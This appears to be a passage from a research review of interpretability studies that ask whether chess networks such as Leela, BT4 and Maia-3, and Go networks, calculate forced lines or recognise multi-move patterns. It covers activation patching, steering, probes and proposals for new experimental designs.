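Sacrifices are more common in forgotten puzzles than in solved ones. In Sandmann and colleagues' general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, chosen without the LD2 filter, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. The share among forgotten puzzles is 87.3% in the filtered set, but part of that comes from the filter, which favours sacrifices whether or not Leela solves the puzzle. Comparing 87.3% with 26% would therefore overstate the difference between forgotten and solved puzzles.

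To measure a preference for safety, Sandmann and colleagues used parts of the evaluation formula in Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 whose formula people wrote by hand. It has separate scores for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a score on average:

preference = sum over legal moves of p(move) × (score after the move − score before it)

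Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a sacrifice that lowers the player's king safety by 40 points, and 30% to a quiet move that raises it by 20. The preference is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22. If a later layer swaps the two probabilities, the preference becomes +2.

In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats. These were ordinary positions, so the shift is a general feature of the network and doesn't by itself explain why the network abandons the right move in a particular puzzle.

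### Steering the network away from safety

To test the explanation, Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activations towards or away from each preference, which researchers call steering. They added the same vector to the activations on all 64 squares:

new h = h + α × (average length of h) × v

The vector v has length 1 and points in the direction that most increases the chosen preference in the final output, averaged over ordinary positions. α sets the strength and sign of the intervention. The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats. This is a large intervention, about half the average length of the activations.

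With this setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is a fair test on new puzzles because the setting was chosen on the general set and the 53 puzzles that appeared in both sets were removed. However, the forgotten set can show only gains, because the network initially fails every puzzle in it.

The general set shows losses as well as gains. With steering, the network solved 519 more puzzles there but failed 129 that it had solved before. In a separate calculation, with the steering strength chosen on half of the puzzles and tested on the other half, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

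They also tried 50 random directions, choosing the strength for each in the same way. Steering with three of the four safety-related preferences did substantially better than these random directions, so the gains don't come from just any disturbance to the network. When the procedure chose among all the Stockfish scores, layers and strengths on one half of the puzzles, it picked the opponent's threats at layer 13 in 180 of 200 random splits. A new study should also test random directions on the forgotten set, because where the correct move is a close second, a push unrelated to safety could be enough to put it first.

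Another possibility is that steering simply favours captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues found that preferences more closely tied to these moves tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But the same three safety-related preferences worked better than this relationship predicts, while the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better.

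The results are good evidence that a late preference for safety contributes to forgetting, but weaker evidence that steering lets the network play a solution it had already found. In the general set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of the puzzles in which the correct move never ranked first at any layer. Together with the total of 519, these percentages imply that nearly half of the gains came from puzzles the network had shown no sign of solving. Part of the effect may be a general push towards aggressive moves, which helps because the winning move in a puzzle is so often aggressive.

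The altered positions can separate these explanations because the original first move no longer works in them. If steering lets the network use what it has already computed, it should raise that move's probability much more in the puzzle than in the altered copy. If the probability rises about as much in both, steering has only made the network more likely to play sacrifices, whether or not they work.

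### Did training reward the safe move?

A network trained to imitate search might play the safe move because the search preferred it. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced T82's training data. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and that move was the most visited in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, so the network more likely learned to play the safe move from other positions.

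For most forgotten puzzles, the late layers also move the network further from the search result it was trained to match. Layer 13 was closer to the search result than the final output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

Removing the last layer would still reduce the number of puzzles solved. Reading the move at layer 13 would recover the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranks first at that layer, but it would lose about 5,500 that the full network solves.

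### What a wrong answer can show

The forgotten puzzles weaken the common argument that a network that misses the right move did not calculate. For example, Leela's many wrong answers on composed problems do not by themselves show that it failed to look ahead.

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The final move is wrong | The network can't be relied on in this position | It may have represented the right line and still preferred another move |
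| The correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer | Something in the network favoured it | This could be a simple preference for captures |
| Patching a future square also has an unusually large effect | Information on that square supports the correct move | A learned multi-move pattern could have the same effect |
| The correct move never ranks first, and patching has no special effect | There is no sign of look-ahead along the recorded line | The network may be following another line, or storing the information elsewhere |

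Sandmann and colleagues selected failures in which the correct move had ranked first and the network could play the rest of the line, so their replication does not show that look-ahead works normally whenever Leela fails. Testing whether missing look-ahead causes some failures requires the puzzles they left out. The evidence would be strongest if patching the 3rd move's square had no special effect in those puzzles but a clear effect in solved puzzles of similar length and type.

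### Building a failure set

A new set should keep every puzzle that passes the difficulty filter and record how the network did on it:

1. Apply the conditions on LD2 and the opponent's reply before looking at the studied network's answer. Use the same thresholds for every group.
2. Read the network's move after each layer, without training a decoder. Record the last layer at which the correct move ranks first, and its probability there.
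3. Sort the puzzles into solved, forgotten and never solved at any layer. Report a stricter forgotten group as well, such as puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at layer 11 or later, to reduce the number of lucky early captures.
4. Play out the recorded line and store the network's probability for each later move. Analyse the failures with and without the 50% condition.
5. Make altered positions with one rule for all groups, based on a fall in log odds, and use an engine to confirm that the original first move fails.
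6. Match the groups by solution length, square pattern, checkmate and sacrifice before comparing them.
7. If the study includes steering, choose its direction and strength on separate puzzles. Report gains and losses on solved puzzles, failures and altered positions, with random directions as a control.

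## Tell calculation from recognised patterns

Sorting puzzles by whether Leela solves them doesn't show how it solves them. In both solved and forgotten puzzles, information on the square of a later move supports the right first move, but a network could hold that information without working out any line. The LessWrong critic p.b., who tested Leela on composed problems, makes the most developed version of this objection.

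### How a pattern can include later moves

p.b. first made the objection in a comment on the blog post by Jenner and colleagues, using their own example. Suppose Leela learns from many games that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, cannot go to g8, and faces a rook or queen that can reach the h-file. At first the network will also favour the sacrifice in positions where it fails. With more training it picks up the exceptions. A black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, and a black knight on g2 guards h4.

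The result is a long list of conditions about where pieces will have to go, one of which depends on the state of h4. If an experimenter replaces the information on h4, the network can no longer check that condition and becomes less likely to choose the knight move, even though it never plays through the moves.

Look-ahead, as p.b. uses the term, is a general procedure that predicts a move, considers the position after it, predicts the next move and judges where the line ends. Such a procedure would also work on combinations that never occurred in training. A network that relied on learned patterns could not find a tactic that had been removed from its training data. In both accounts h4 holds useful information, but they differ on how the information got there.

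For this reason, the main results on filtered puzzles fit both.

| Result | If Leela works out the line | If Leela recognises a multi-move pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Patching h4 lowers the odds of the knight move | h4 holds the rook's future move | h4 holds a condition of the pattern |
| L12H12 connects h4 to g6 | The future move informs the present one | The condition reaches the move it supports |
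| Blocking rook heads at h4 does damage | The network can't work out what the rook does there | The network can't check that a rook on h4 attacks the king |
| A probe predicts h4 | The network has represented the line | The pattern singles out the square that matters |

A stricter probe control does not separate calculation from recognised patterns either. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* trained probes on an image generator that draws its chosen move on a picture of the board. One baseline probe received a description of the board and the true first move. Probes on the generator's internal features predicted the reply and the follow-up better than this baseline, even though the targets left out squares that earlier moves had used. This rules out the explanation that the probes only derive the later moves from the board and the first move, but a network that stores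 the important squares of a familiar attack would pass the same test.

The results are still evidence against the idea that Leela stores each attack separately. The attention head L12H12 matters in thousands of different puzzles, and *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* found similar mechanisms for moves at different distances into the future. p.b. accepts that Leela has general parts, such as circuits that compute whether a piece can reach a square.

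*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a feature in BT4 that may be one of these parts. It responds to squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check, if the piece can get there within two moves and at most two pieces stand in the way. This description was correct in 98.3% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 39.5% of the cases that fit the description. A component like this takes two moves into account without needing to play them out in order. Whether Leela can combine such parts correctly when the combination is new is still disputed.

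### The test on composed problems

p.b. reasoned that the value head could help. A player who chooses a first move because it forces mate also knows that the position is won. If Leela finds the mate, its predicted chance of winning should therefore be high. If it only recognises a promising first move, the prediction could stay moderate or low.

The test used composed problems because they are unusual positions for a chess network, which should make a failure to generalise easier to notice. p.b. collected 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left. In many of these, several moves win and the solution is only the fastest, so p.b. kept the 1,895 with a single winning move. In 1,274 of those, White mates in fewer than ten moves.

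Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895. A random choice among 30 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time, so the network clearly picks up something useful. p.b. drew on four further results to argue that it was mostly not calculation:

- Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones. Longer mates are harder for people and for search programs, which have more to work out.
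- On the mates it solved, its predicted chance of winning was about 40% at every depth. A person would become less certain as the line grew longer, because each extra move is another chance to overlook something.
- On the mates it failed, the prediction was about 30%. The two distributions looked much alike, with no jump in confidence when the network had the right move.
- Even on solved problems, the predicted chance of winning fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material. A player who has calculated a forced mate can ignore the material.

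p.b. took this to mean that Leela senses potential in a position by recognising several tactical motifs, without determining how they combine into a win. The post's conclusion was that deliberate calculation does not account for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles. It also conceded that a mixture could produce the same results, with patterns doing most of the work and look-ahead helping occasionally.

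### Jenner's reply and the remaining dispute

Jenner's explanation was that Leela had guessed many of the first moves. A weak-network filter would have helped to exclude problems where guessing works. This explanation would account for Leela's low predicted chances of winning, because it implies that Leela had not found the mate in most of the problems it "solved".

A rough calculation shows how much luck the figures allow. Suppose that Leela's prediction averages 30% when it guesses the first move, as in the failed mates, and 63% when it has worked something out. The second figure is the average that Sandmann and colleagues found on filtered puzzles that Leela solves. An overall average of 40% would then mean that Leela had worked something out in

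(40 − 30) / (63 − 30) = 30%

of the mates it solved. If the prediction rose to 95% whenever it found a mate, the share would be 15%. Both assumptions are crude, but they show that the small gap between 40% and 30% is compatible with some look-ahead and a great deal of guessing.

Jenner also predicted that patching would have smaller effects on p.b.'s problems than on the filtered puzzles. This is worth checking because, if information on later squares mattered just as much in problems where Leela seems to have missed the mate, the patching results would be weaker evidence of look-ahead than they appear. Smaller effects would fit Jenner's explanation, though Jenner acknowledged they could have other causes.

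Jenner and p.b. agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner had already allowed that look-ahead may contribute little to Leela's strength, and expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But Jenner does not think p.b.'s test rules out a larger contribution, because it used one narrow set of problems.

They also disagree about whether there is a boundary between pattern recognition and calculation. Jenner describes a continuum in which a network could learn the knight sacrifice for exactly these squares, then for the mirror image, then learn that the h7 pawn doesn't really protect g6 and apply this to captures by other pieces. Each step makes the rule more general, and Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle. p.b. expects a turning point in training, after which a network has learned a search procedure and begins to shed much of its stored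 knowledge because it no longer needs it. p.b. doubts that Leela has reached this point. Jenner would also say it hasn't, but isn't sure that the concept is clear. By the end of the exchange, Jenner could not name an experiment for which they would clearly predict different results.

### What composed problems mix together

The finding about depth looks like the strongest part of p.b.'s case, but p.b.'s own explanation for it weakens the test. The composer of a short mate has few moves in which to show an idea, so the first move has to carry more of the surprise. Depth and surprise therefore change together, and the solve rate can rise with depth even if each extra move makes a problem harder. In this invented example, Leela does worse on the deeper mates whether or not the first move looks natural:

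| | Mate in 2 | Mate in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate, natural first move | 80% | 70% |
| Solve rate, surprising first move | 40% | 30% |
| Share of problems with a natural first move | 20% | 80% |
| Solve rate overall | 48% | 62% |

The range of depths is also a problem. Counting both players' moves, a mate in four takes seven moves and a mate in nine takes 17. Nobody has found signs of look-ahead in T82 much beyond the 7th move. When Leela gets the first move of a mate in nine right, it has almost certainly not calculated the whole line, but we can infer little from this about whether it calculates shorter ones.

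Unusual positions also make failures hard to interpret. A composed position might lead the network to misjudge an attack or a pinned piece, which would look the same as a failure to calculate. The value head adds uncertainty because its prediction can stay low even when the network has found support for the winning move, as happens on forgotten puzzles.

### Designs on which the accounts differ

| Design | If the network works out lines | If it recognises patterns | Tried so far |
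|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate against depth, with equally surprising first moves | Falls as the line grows longer | Follows how familiar the position is | Only without matching the first moves |
| Familiar pieces in new arrangements | Tactics still work | Tactics fail where the arrangement is new | Yes, on other networks |
| A familiar attack that one distant piece spoils | Notices new spoilers | Notices only spoilers like those in training | In Go, but not systematically in chess |
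| Retraining on a task with different goals | Quick, and extends to longer lines | Slow, or limited to the lengths practised | No |

### Depth without a composer

Lichess mates show the opposite trend from p.b.'s. BT4's solve rate fell from 97.0% on mates in two to 70.7% on mates in five. Longer lines give a network more chances to go wrong, which explains only part of the drop. Solving 97% of mates in two implies a success rate of about 98.5% on each of the player's moves, and at that rate BT4 would solve 93% of mates in five. The rest of the drop could come from the extra calculation or from long combinations being rarer in training.

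Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) removed the composer's influence in *On the Road to Perfection?* by testing an older Leela network on every legal position in a group of three- and four-piece endgames, for which databases record the correct result. In queen against rook, the policy network gave up a win or a draw in 4,011 of about 1.58 million positions, sometimes when the win was only a few moves away. With 400 steps of external search, only 46 mistakes remained, all in positions that needed longer lines.

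The policy network made mistakes more often at depths with fewer positions. This suggests that it was recognising patterns, since a network that reliably calculated short wins should rarely miss even uncommon ones. The evidence is indirect because Haque and colleagues counted positions in the database, not in Leela's training games. The network also had an older, convolutional design, so T82 might behave differently.

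*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* gives similar evidence about BT4, a modern network, from a single position. White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the mating move's low probability to features that overweight defensive duties involving White's g2 pawn. A network that tested each capture for checkmate would have put the mating move first, so BT4 seems to have weighed cues for and against it here. The researchers picked this case to illustrate a blind spot, so it doesn't show how often BT4 decides this way.

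A cleaner test would group Lichess puzzles by the probability LD2 gives to the first move, then compare puzzles of different lengths within each group, scoring only the first move. The search measure from Feng and colleagues is less suitable for this grouping because Stockfish probably needs a deeper search to settle on the first move of a longer mate. Matching puzzles on that measure would therefore remove some of the difference in length that the test is meant to study.

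### Positions unlike those in training

To test a network on new positions, an experimenter has to know which positions it trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's choices. They first removed about 2.5 million positions with more pieces of one type than a side has at the start, such as three queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise in real games when a pawn promotes.

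The network got the whole line right in 54.7% of 1,000 Lichess puzzles with such piece sets, compared with 58.8% of 1,000 ordinary puzzles. The margin of error on this difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so there may be no real drop. The network evidently doesn't need to have seen a particular set of pieces before. But each of three queens still moves like any other queen, and the attack itself may be familiar, so the result is much stronger evidence against memorised boards than against recognised multi-move patterns.

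Performance fell further in less familiar positions. In a tournament of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, the network finished just behind Stockfish at level 1, whereas in standard chess it had finished just behind level 3. But its Lichess ratings in the two forms were nearly equal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this may be because its human opponents also rely on familiar positions.

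The most extreme boards had two kings, two to four white rooks and three to 15 white knights. The network still made a legal move 90.2% of the time, but it matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2% of positions and one of its top ten in 13.8%. A random choice among 70 legal moves would be in the top ten about as often. The network seems to have kept the rules but lost the ability to choose good moves. The scores may exaggerate this failure, though, because White may have dozens of winning moves with so many extra pieces, and the test counted most of them as errors.

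*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) applied a similar idea to language models, using positions with randomly placed pieces and fewer pawns, because pawn structures account for most of what makes a position familiar. The resulting positions are unfamiliar and mostly tactical, so a model has to calculate. The models' performance collapsed, which is evidence that they calculate poorly, but this evidence doesn't apply to a specialised chess network.

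Together, these tests suggest that chess transformers recombine familiar parts well but lose much of their skill as the whole board becomes unfamiliar. We would expect this from general pattern recognition. However, a look-ahead procedure that relies on learned move predictions would also get worse if those predictions became unreliable, so the drop in skill alone doesn't rule out look-ahead.

### One distant piece

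Adding a single piece to a familiar attack leaves the rest of the board normal. The stripped-down knight sacrifice shows how a set of such positions could work.

| Pieces added | Does the sacrifice work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The rook gives checkmate on h4 |
| Black bishop on d2 | No | The bishop can block on h6 |
| Black bishop on d2, white pawn on e3 | Yes | The pawn stands in the bishop's way |
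| Black knight on g2 | No | The knight can take the rook on h4 |

The third board matters most because a network that has learned to reject the sacrifice whenever a bishop stands on d2 will wrongly reject it there, while a network that calculates the line should accept it again. A stronger version of the test would leave certain blockers out of the training data, as Mészáros and colleagues did with extra pieces. p.b. argued that a network that relies on patterns would then fail even if it had a general circuit for bishop moves, because it would never have learned to connect that circuit with this attack.

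Jenner and colleagues' altered positions can't serve as this test because the program kept only changes that made Leela abandon the original move. Any changes that Leela did not respond to were discarded. A researcher could use Stockfish to find every change that spoils the solution, then measure how often Leela abandons the original move and whether it fails to do so more often when the change is distant or unusual.

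### Ladders in Go

Ladders in Go are a natural version of this experiment. Players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker threatens capture with each move and the defender has only one way to extend the group, so every reply is forced and the stones zigzag across the board. If they reach the edge, the attacker captures them all. If one of the defender's other stones lies in the path, the group escapes. A ladder can run for 30 moves or more, and one distant stone decides the outcome. Human beginners learn to read ladders quickly.

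*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) examines how Leela Zero, the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero descends, evaluates ladders without external search. Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether they contained a ladder breaker, a distant stone that changes the ladder's outcome. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the distant stone clearly affected its output.

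Patching then showed where the network makes this judgement. Leela Zero has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, which are maps of numbers over the board. Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five layers reproduced 79.9% of the breaker's effect. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, and in Du's example it needed at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder. The network therefore made the judgement almost as soon as the information could arrive. If it played out one move per convolution, a 30-move ladder would take 30 convolutions, but the first five layers contain only about ten.

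Du also moved one stone so that there was no ladder. The network's preferred moves changed completely, but channel 118 hardly changed. It seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, whether or not there is a ladder for it to break. Some other channels seemed to play the ladder out, but they had no causal role. Du concluded that Leela Zero evaluates ladders with simple heuristics rather than internal search.

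This result is the clearest support for the pattern account from any of these designs. A researcher who had looked only at the activations might have wrongly reported that the network simulates the ladder. However, Du's boards were so simple that a rule that looks for a stone along the diagonal gives the right answer on all of them. A better set would include boards where the attacker has already made the breaker harmless.

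Training records from another Go network support the same conclusion. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) tested the network on 100 ladder scenarios during training and found that its skill rose and fell. It still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 steps of external search per move. The researchers suspected that it memorised specific situations, and Facebook AI (2019) added that each extra length of ladder probably required extra training. A network that had learned a general procedure for following a forced line would not need to learn each length separately.

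Part of the difficulty may lie in the design of these networks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added a small output to each of two frozen Go networks and trained it to predict ladder results. On 166,500 test ladders, half of them escapes, it was right 59.15% of the time with a purely convolutional network and 80.01% with one that included attention layers. Attention connects distant points directly, which would help equally with recognising a pattern and calculating. T82 uses attention throughout, so the Go results can't simply be applied to it. A new ladder study should avoid KataGo, a stronger Go program, because its programmers supply ladder information as an input, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

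### Retraining and erased motifs

p.b. proposed fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. Knowledge of how an opponent best resists is useless there, but a procedure for following a line of moves would still help. Jenner expects that Leela would learn helpmates faster than a new network, mostly because of knowledge closer to patterns. Faster learning alone would therefore not decide the matter, and p.b. also thought the outcome would be hard to interpret. Training on short helpmates and testing on longer ones would be more informative, because familiarity with pieces and mating positions should help less with the added length.

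p.b.'s other proposal concerns a network that predicts both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate. The experimenter would remove one tactical motif from the examples of forced mates but leave it in the examples of good moves. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the end should still recognise the mate, while p.b. expects one that relies on patterns to miss it. Jenner expects the prediction to carry over for a narrow motif, and is less sure about a broad one such as all mates on the back rank. If both outputs share most of the network, a success could also come from shared patterns. The experiment would need several motifs of different breadth, and networks that share more or less of their computation between the two outputs.

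## Find out what tactical themes and forced lines leave unseen

Removing a motif from a network's training data is a useful test only if the network, like chess players, represents the motif as a single concept. Most look-ahead experiments depend on a similar assumption. In these experiments, researchers start with ideas that people developed for teaching and solving puzzles, such as the sacrifice and the forced win, and look for a matching mechanism in the network. They also use these ideas to choose the positions in the dataset, so they cannot find a mechanism that operates only in other positions.

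### What the puzzle rules exclude

Jenner and colleagues note that in their puzzles the player always has an advantage and only one move maintains it. The filter also requires the opponent's reply to be predictable. These rules make experiments easier to interpret, but they remove much of what a player does in an ordinary game.

| Rule of the puzzle set | Mechanism that would go undetected | Positions that could show it |
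|---|---|---|
| One move wins | Choosing between several good plans | Two sound first moves that lead to different plans |
| The reply is forced | Checking more than one defence | Two reasonable replies that need different answers |
| The line wins material or gives mate | Noticing a threat and preventing it | One quiet move stops a threat that would otherwise succeed |
| The gain comes within a few moves | Moving a piece to a better square over many moves | A slow regrouping that works in several move orders |
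| The player stands better | Defending a bad position | Only one move holds a draw |

The two-line puzzles in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* come closest to a choice between plans, but each pairs the right move with a tempting mistake. If both moves are sound, the log odds of one move are a poor measure. An experimenter could instead make an altered position that spoils only one plan, for example by blocking the file its rook needs. Patching the rook's destination square should then shift probability to the other plan's first move. If the total probability of the two moves falls sharply, the intervention has probably just damaged the network.

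Checking several defences has a different logic from finding one's own best move. The player can choose a favourite continuation, but has to be ready for every reply:

value of a first move = the lowest value, over all replies, of the player's best follow-up

Suppose Black can capture a sacrificed piece with a pawn or a bishop, and White needs a different answer to each capture. The sacrifice works only if both answers work, so patching the target square of either answer should lower the odds the network gives the sacrifice. If the network follows only the likeliest capture, patching just one of the two squares should have this effect. The experiment needs two altered positions, each of which spoils one answer. The existing filter discards puzzles in which White needs different answers to different captures.

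In preventive play, the most important future move is the one the player stops the opponent from making. That move isn't in the recorded line, so the line gives no square to patch. An engine could supply one by letting the player pass and finding the opponent's best move, as long as the player isn't in check. The altered position should remove the threat instead of spoiling the solution. The network should then prefer a more active move, because the preventive one has no purpose.

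Predicting the 3rd move makes little sense for slow manoeuvres, because a knight may reach a good square after four moves or six, with other useful moves in between. A probe could instead predict where the knight will stand ten moves later in most of an engine's best lines. For defence, the Lichess "equality" puzzles are readily available, although they still have one correct move at each turn.

### Testing themes on a network that imitates people

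Litman tested whether a theme describes anything in a network, using a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which imitates human play at a chosen rating. The network takes the rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play, so changing the rating doesn't change any of the network's parameters.

This version has eight layers, numbered from 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each. For a given move, Litman removed the output of each of the 128 heads in turn and recorded how much the move's logit changed, ignoring the sign. The average depth of these effects is

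depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where both sums run over all the heads. Suppose that the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1. The depth is then (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3 at a higher rating, the depth rises to 4, even though the early heads contribute as much as before.

In positions where a knight fork of the king and queen was Maia-3's first choice at every rating, the fork's depth rose by 0.88 layers between ratings of 700 and 2500, with an increase at each of the 18 steps of 100 points. But every other kind of move Litman measured also shifted deeper, including quiet moves and blunders. To compare themes, Litman therefore subtracted the shift of the best other move in the same position. Across all 500 knight forks, the fork shifted by 0.850 and the best other move by 0.337, an excess of 0.513.

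The other rows in this selection each use 350 Lichess puzzles.

| Theme | Excess shift in layers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | +0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Smothered mate (a mate by a knight) | +0.300 | 0.258 to 0.344 |
| Discovered attack | +0.279 | 0.220 to 0.344 |
| Fork by any piece on any two targets | +0.202 | 0.156 to 0.249 |
| Mate in 1 | +0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
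| Mate in 2 | +0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in 3 | +0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Very long solution | +0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Pin | +0.084 | 0.039 to 0.131 |
| Sacrifice | +0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

The three mates do not clearly differ in how far they shifted. The largest gap is between the mate in 1 and the mate in 2. The mate in 1 shifted further by 0.056, with a margin of error of about 0.062. If the shift reflected the number of moves a solver has to calculate, longer mates should have shifted further.

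For sacrifices, an excess near zero means that the solution shifts about as much as the best alternative, so it may still shift. The result still differs from the one for Leela, where the 3rd move's square matters most in lines whose first two moves share a target square, many of which are sacrifices. The two networks were trained differently, and the measures also differ. Evidently, a theme that is important on one measure may not show up on another.

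The single label "fork" covers cases that differ by piece. The interaction between the attack on the king and the attack on the queen can be calculated from the shifts Litman published for edited boards. It is 0.68 layers for knights, 0.32 for bishops and 0.16 for rooks, each with a margin of about 0.07 if the four measurements vary independently. For pawns, the fork and the check alone shift by about the same amount. Averaging all forks together would mix these cases, and Litman suggests that Maia-3 organizes its knowledge more by piece than by type of move.

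### Why deeper heads don't mean more look-ahead

A layer is a step of computation inside the network, not a move on the board. Litman's measure locates the heads that affect a move, but it does not show whether they carry information about later moves. The largest shift comes from a knight fork of the king and queen, which needs little calculation because a player can see from the current position that the knight would attack both pieces.

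The individual heads also suggest a simpler explanation. One head in layer 2 contributes roughly the same amount at every rating. Two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, contribute four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700, and together account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at 2500. L5H2 appears to connect valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. These connections are geometric relations on the current board, and they could become more important without the model representing any later move.

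Litman points out that the direction of the shift matches van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people plan deeper as they gain experience. But the opposite result would also have been easy to explain. The psychologist Tom Griffiths told Litman that one might expect a more skilled network to compute forks earlier, leaving more layers to use the result.

Litman's method could still support a look-ahead experiment. A researcher could patch the third move's target square in the same puzzle at several ratings. If stronger simulated players rely more on future moves, the effect of patching should grow with the rating, and more so in puzzles that LD2 misses than in easy ones.

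### Starting from the network's own features

Many studies start with a human concept and search a network for it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) does this with the 270-million-parameter network trained by Ruoss and colleagues. For each concept, it looks for a direction v in the activations r such that v · r is higher in positions with the concept than in those without it. This method needs labelled positions, so it can't find a concept that nobody has labelled.

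*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* begins with BT4's activations on ordinary Lichess games instead. The training sample contained 800 million squares, or 12.5 million boards. For each layer, the researchers trained one substitute for the attention step and one for the feed-forward step. Each substitute has 16,384 features but may use only 30 of them on any square to reproduce the original output. This restriction encourages each feature to specialise. The training uses no chess themes.

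To explain a move, the researchers switch off each active feature and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and then test how these affect one another. Their main example is the position in which BT4 gives only 28.8% to an immediate checkmate, queen takes h7. A white bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black has a rook on f7. Several interventions changed the probability of the mate:

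| Intervention | Probability of queen takes h7 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Copy a feature for squares the rook defends from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn from g2 | 91.7% |
| Switch off one feature that marks the pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The copied rook feature makes BT4 treat h7 as defended, so it makes sense that BT4 favours the mate less. The g2 pawn's effect is more surprising because that pawn plays no part in the mating attack. The researchers suggest that it makes White's queen and king seem secure, which biases BT4 towards a more conservative capture.

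The intervention shows that information about this pawn suppresses the mate, but how it does so is less certain. Switching off the pawn feature raised the probability of the mate by about 62 percentage points and also weakened a feature for queen exchanges by 37%. When the researchers suppressed the exchange feature directly, at twice the usual strength, the probability of the mate rose by less than four percentage points. Most of the effect must therefore come through other routes, or depend on several features changing together.

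The filtered puzzle set could not have revealed this problem, because it excludes puzzles with one-move solutions and those where the studied network gives the correct move less than 50% probability. The rules for altered positions would also exclude the removal of the g2 pawn, because they keep only changes that make the correct move less likely. They can identify information that supports a solution, but not an irrelevant piece that lowers the probability the network gives to the correct move.

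The same study gives examples of mechanisms that puzzle rules tend to leave out. In one position, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to defend that square. A layer 13 feature on h7 encodes that the knight can defend it, and a layer 14 feature carries information from h7 to the square where the knight lands. In another position, BT4 plays queen to c4, which gives check and also stops a mate threat. A puzzle record would show the check and its follow-up but not the threat.

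BT4 also finds a knight sacrifice on e5 that a player rated above 2100 might miss. The features behind the move concern an open file, a future queen check, a bishop's development and a likely reply. BT4 gives the move 42.7%, so a filter requiring 50% would discard this position too. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases are evidence that such computations exist but not that they are common.

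### Concepts from AlphaZero's own plans

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the ideas behind whole plans. They selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This method resembles filtering with a weaker network, but it does not require a forced win.

AlphaZero's search supplied its chosen line and several lines it rejected. The researchers then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones:

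v · (activations on the chosen line's board t) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line's board t), for every step t

Such a vector describes something the chosen plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds something the plan avoids. Schut and colleagues call this avoidance prophylactic planning. Their method can therefore find preventive ideas that a record of one winning line leaves out.

In one example, AlphaZero plays a bishop to g5 to provoke the pawn move h6, then retreats to e3. A grandmaster in the study moved the bishop directly to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker, and in one line this makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Another position from the same concept calls for a quiet queen move to d2, which stops a black knight from reaching e4, but no common tactical theme covers both moves.

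These concepts do not by themselves show look-ahead inside the network. AlphaZero's external search produces the lines, and the activations come from running the network on each position in those lines. A vector may therefore capture what the network detects once a plan is under way. A further test could check whether the vector already distinguishes a line's first position, where the plan works, from an altered copy where it fails.

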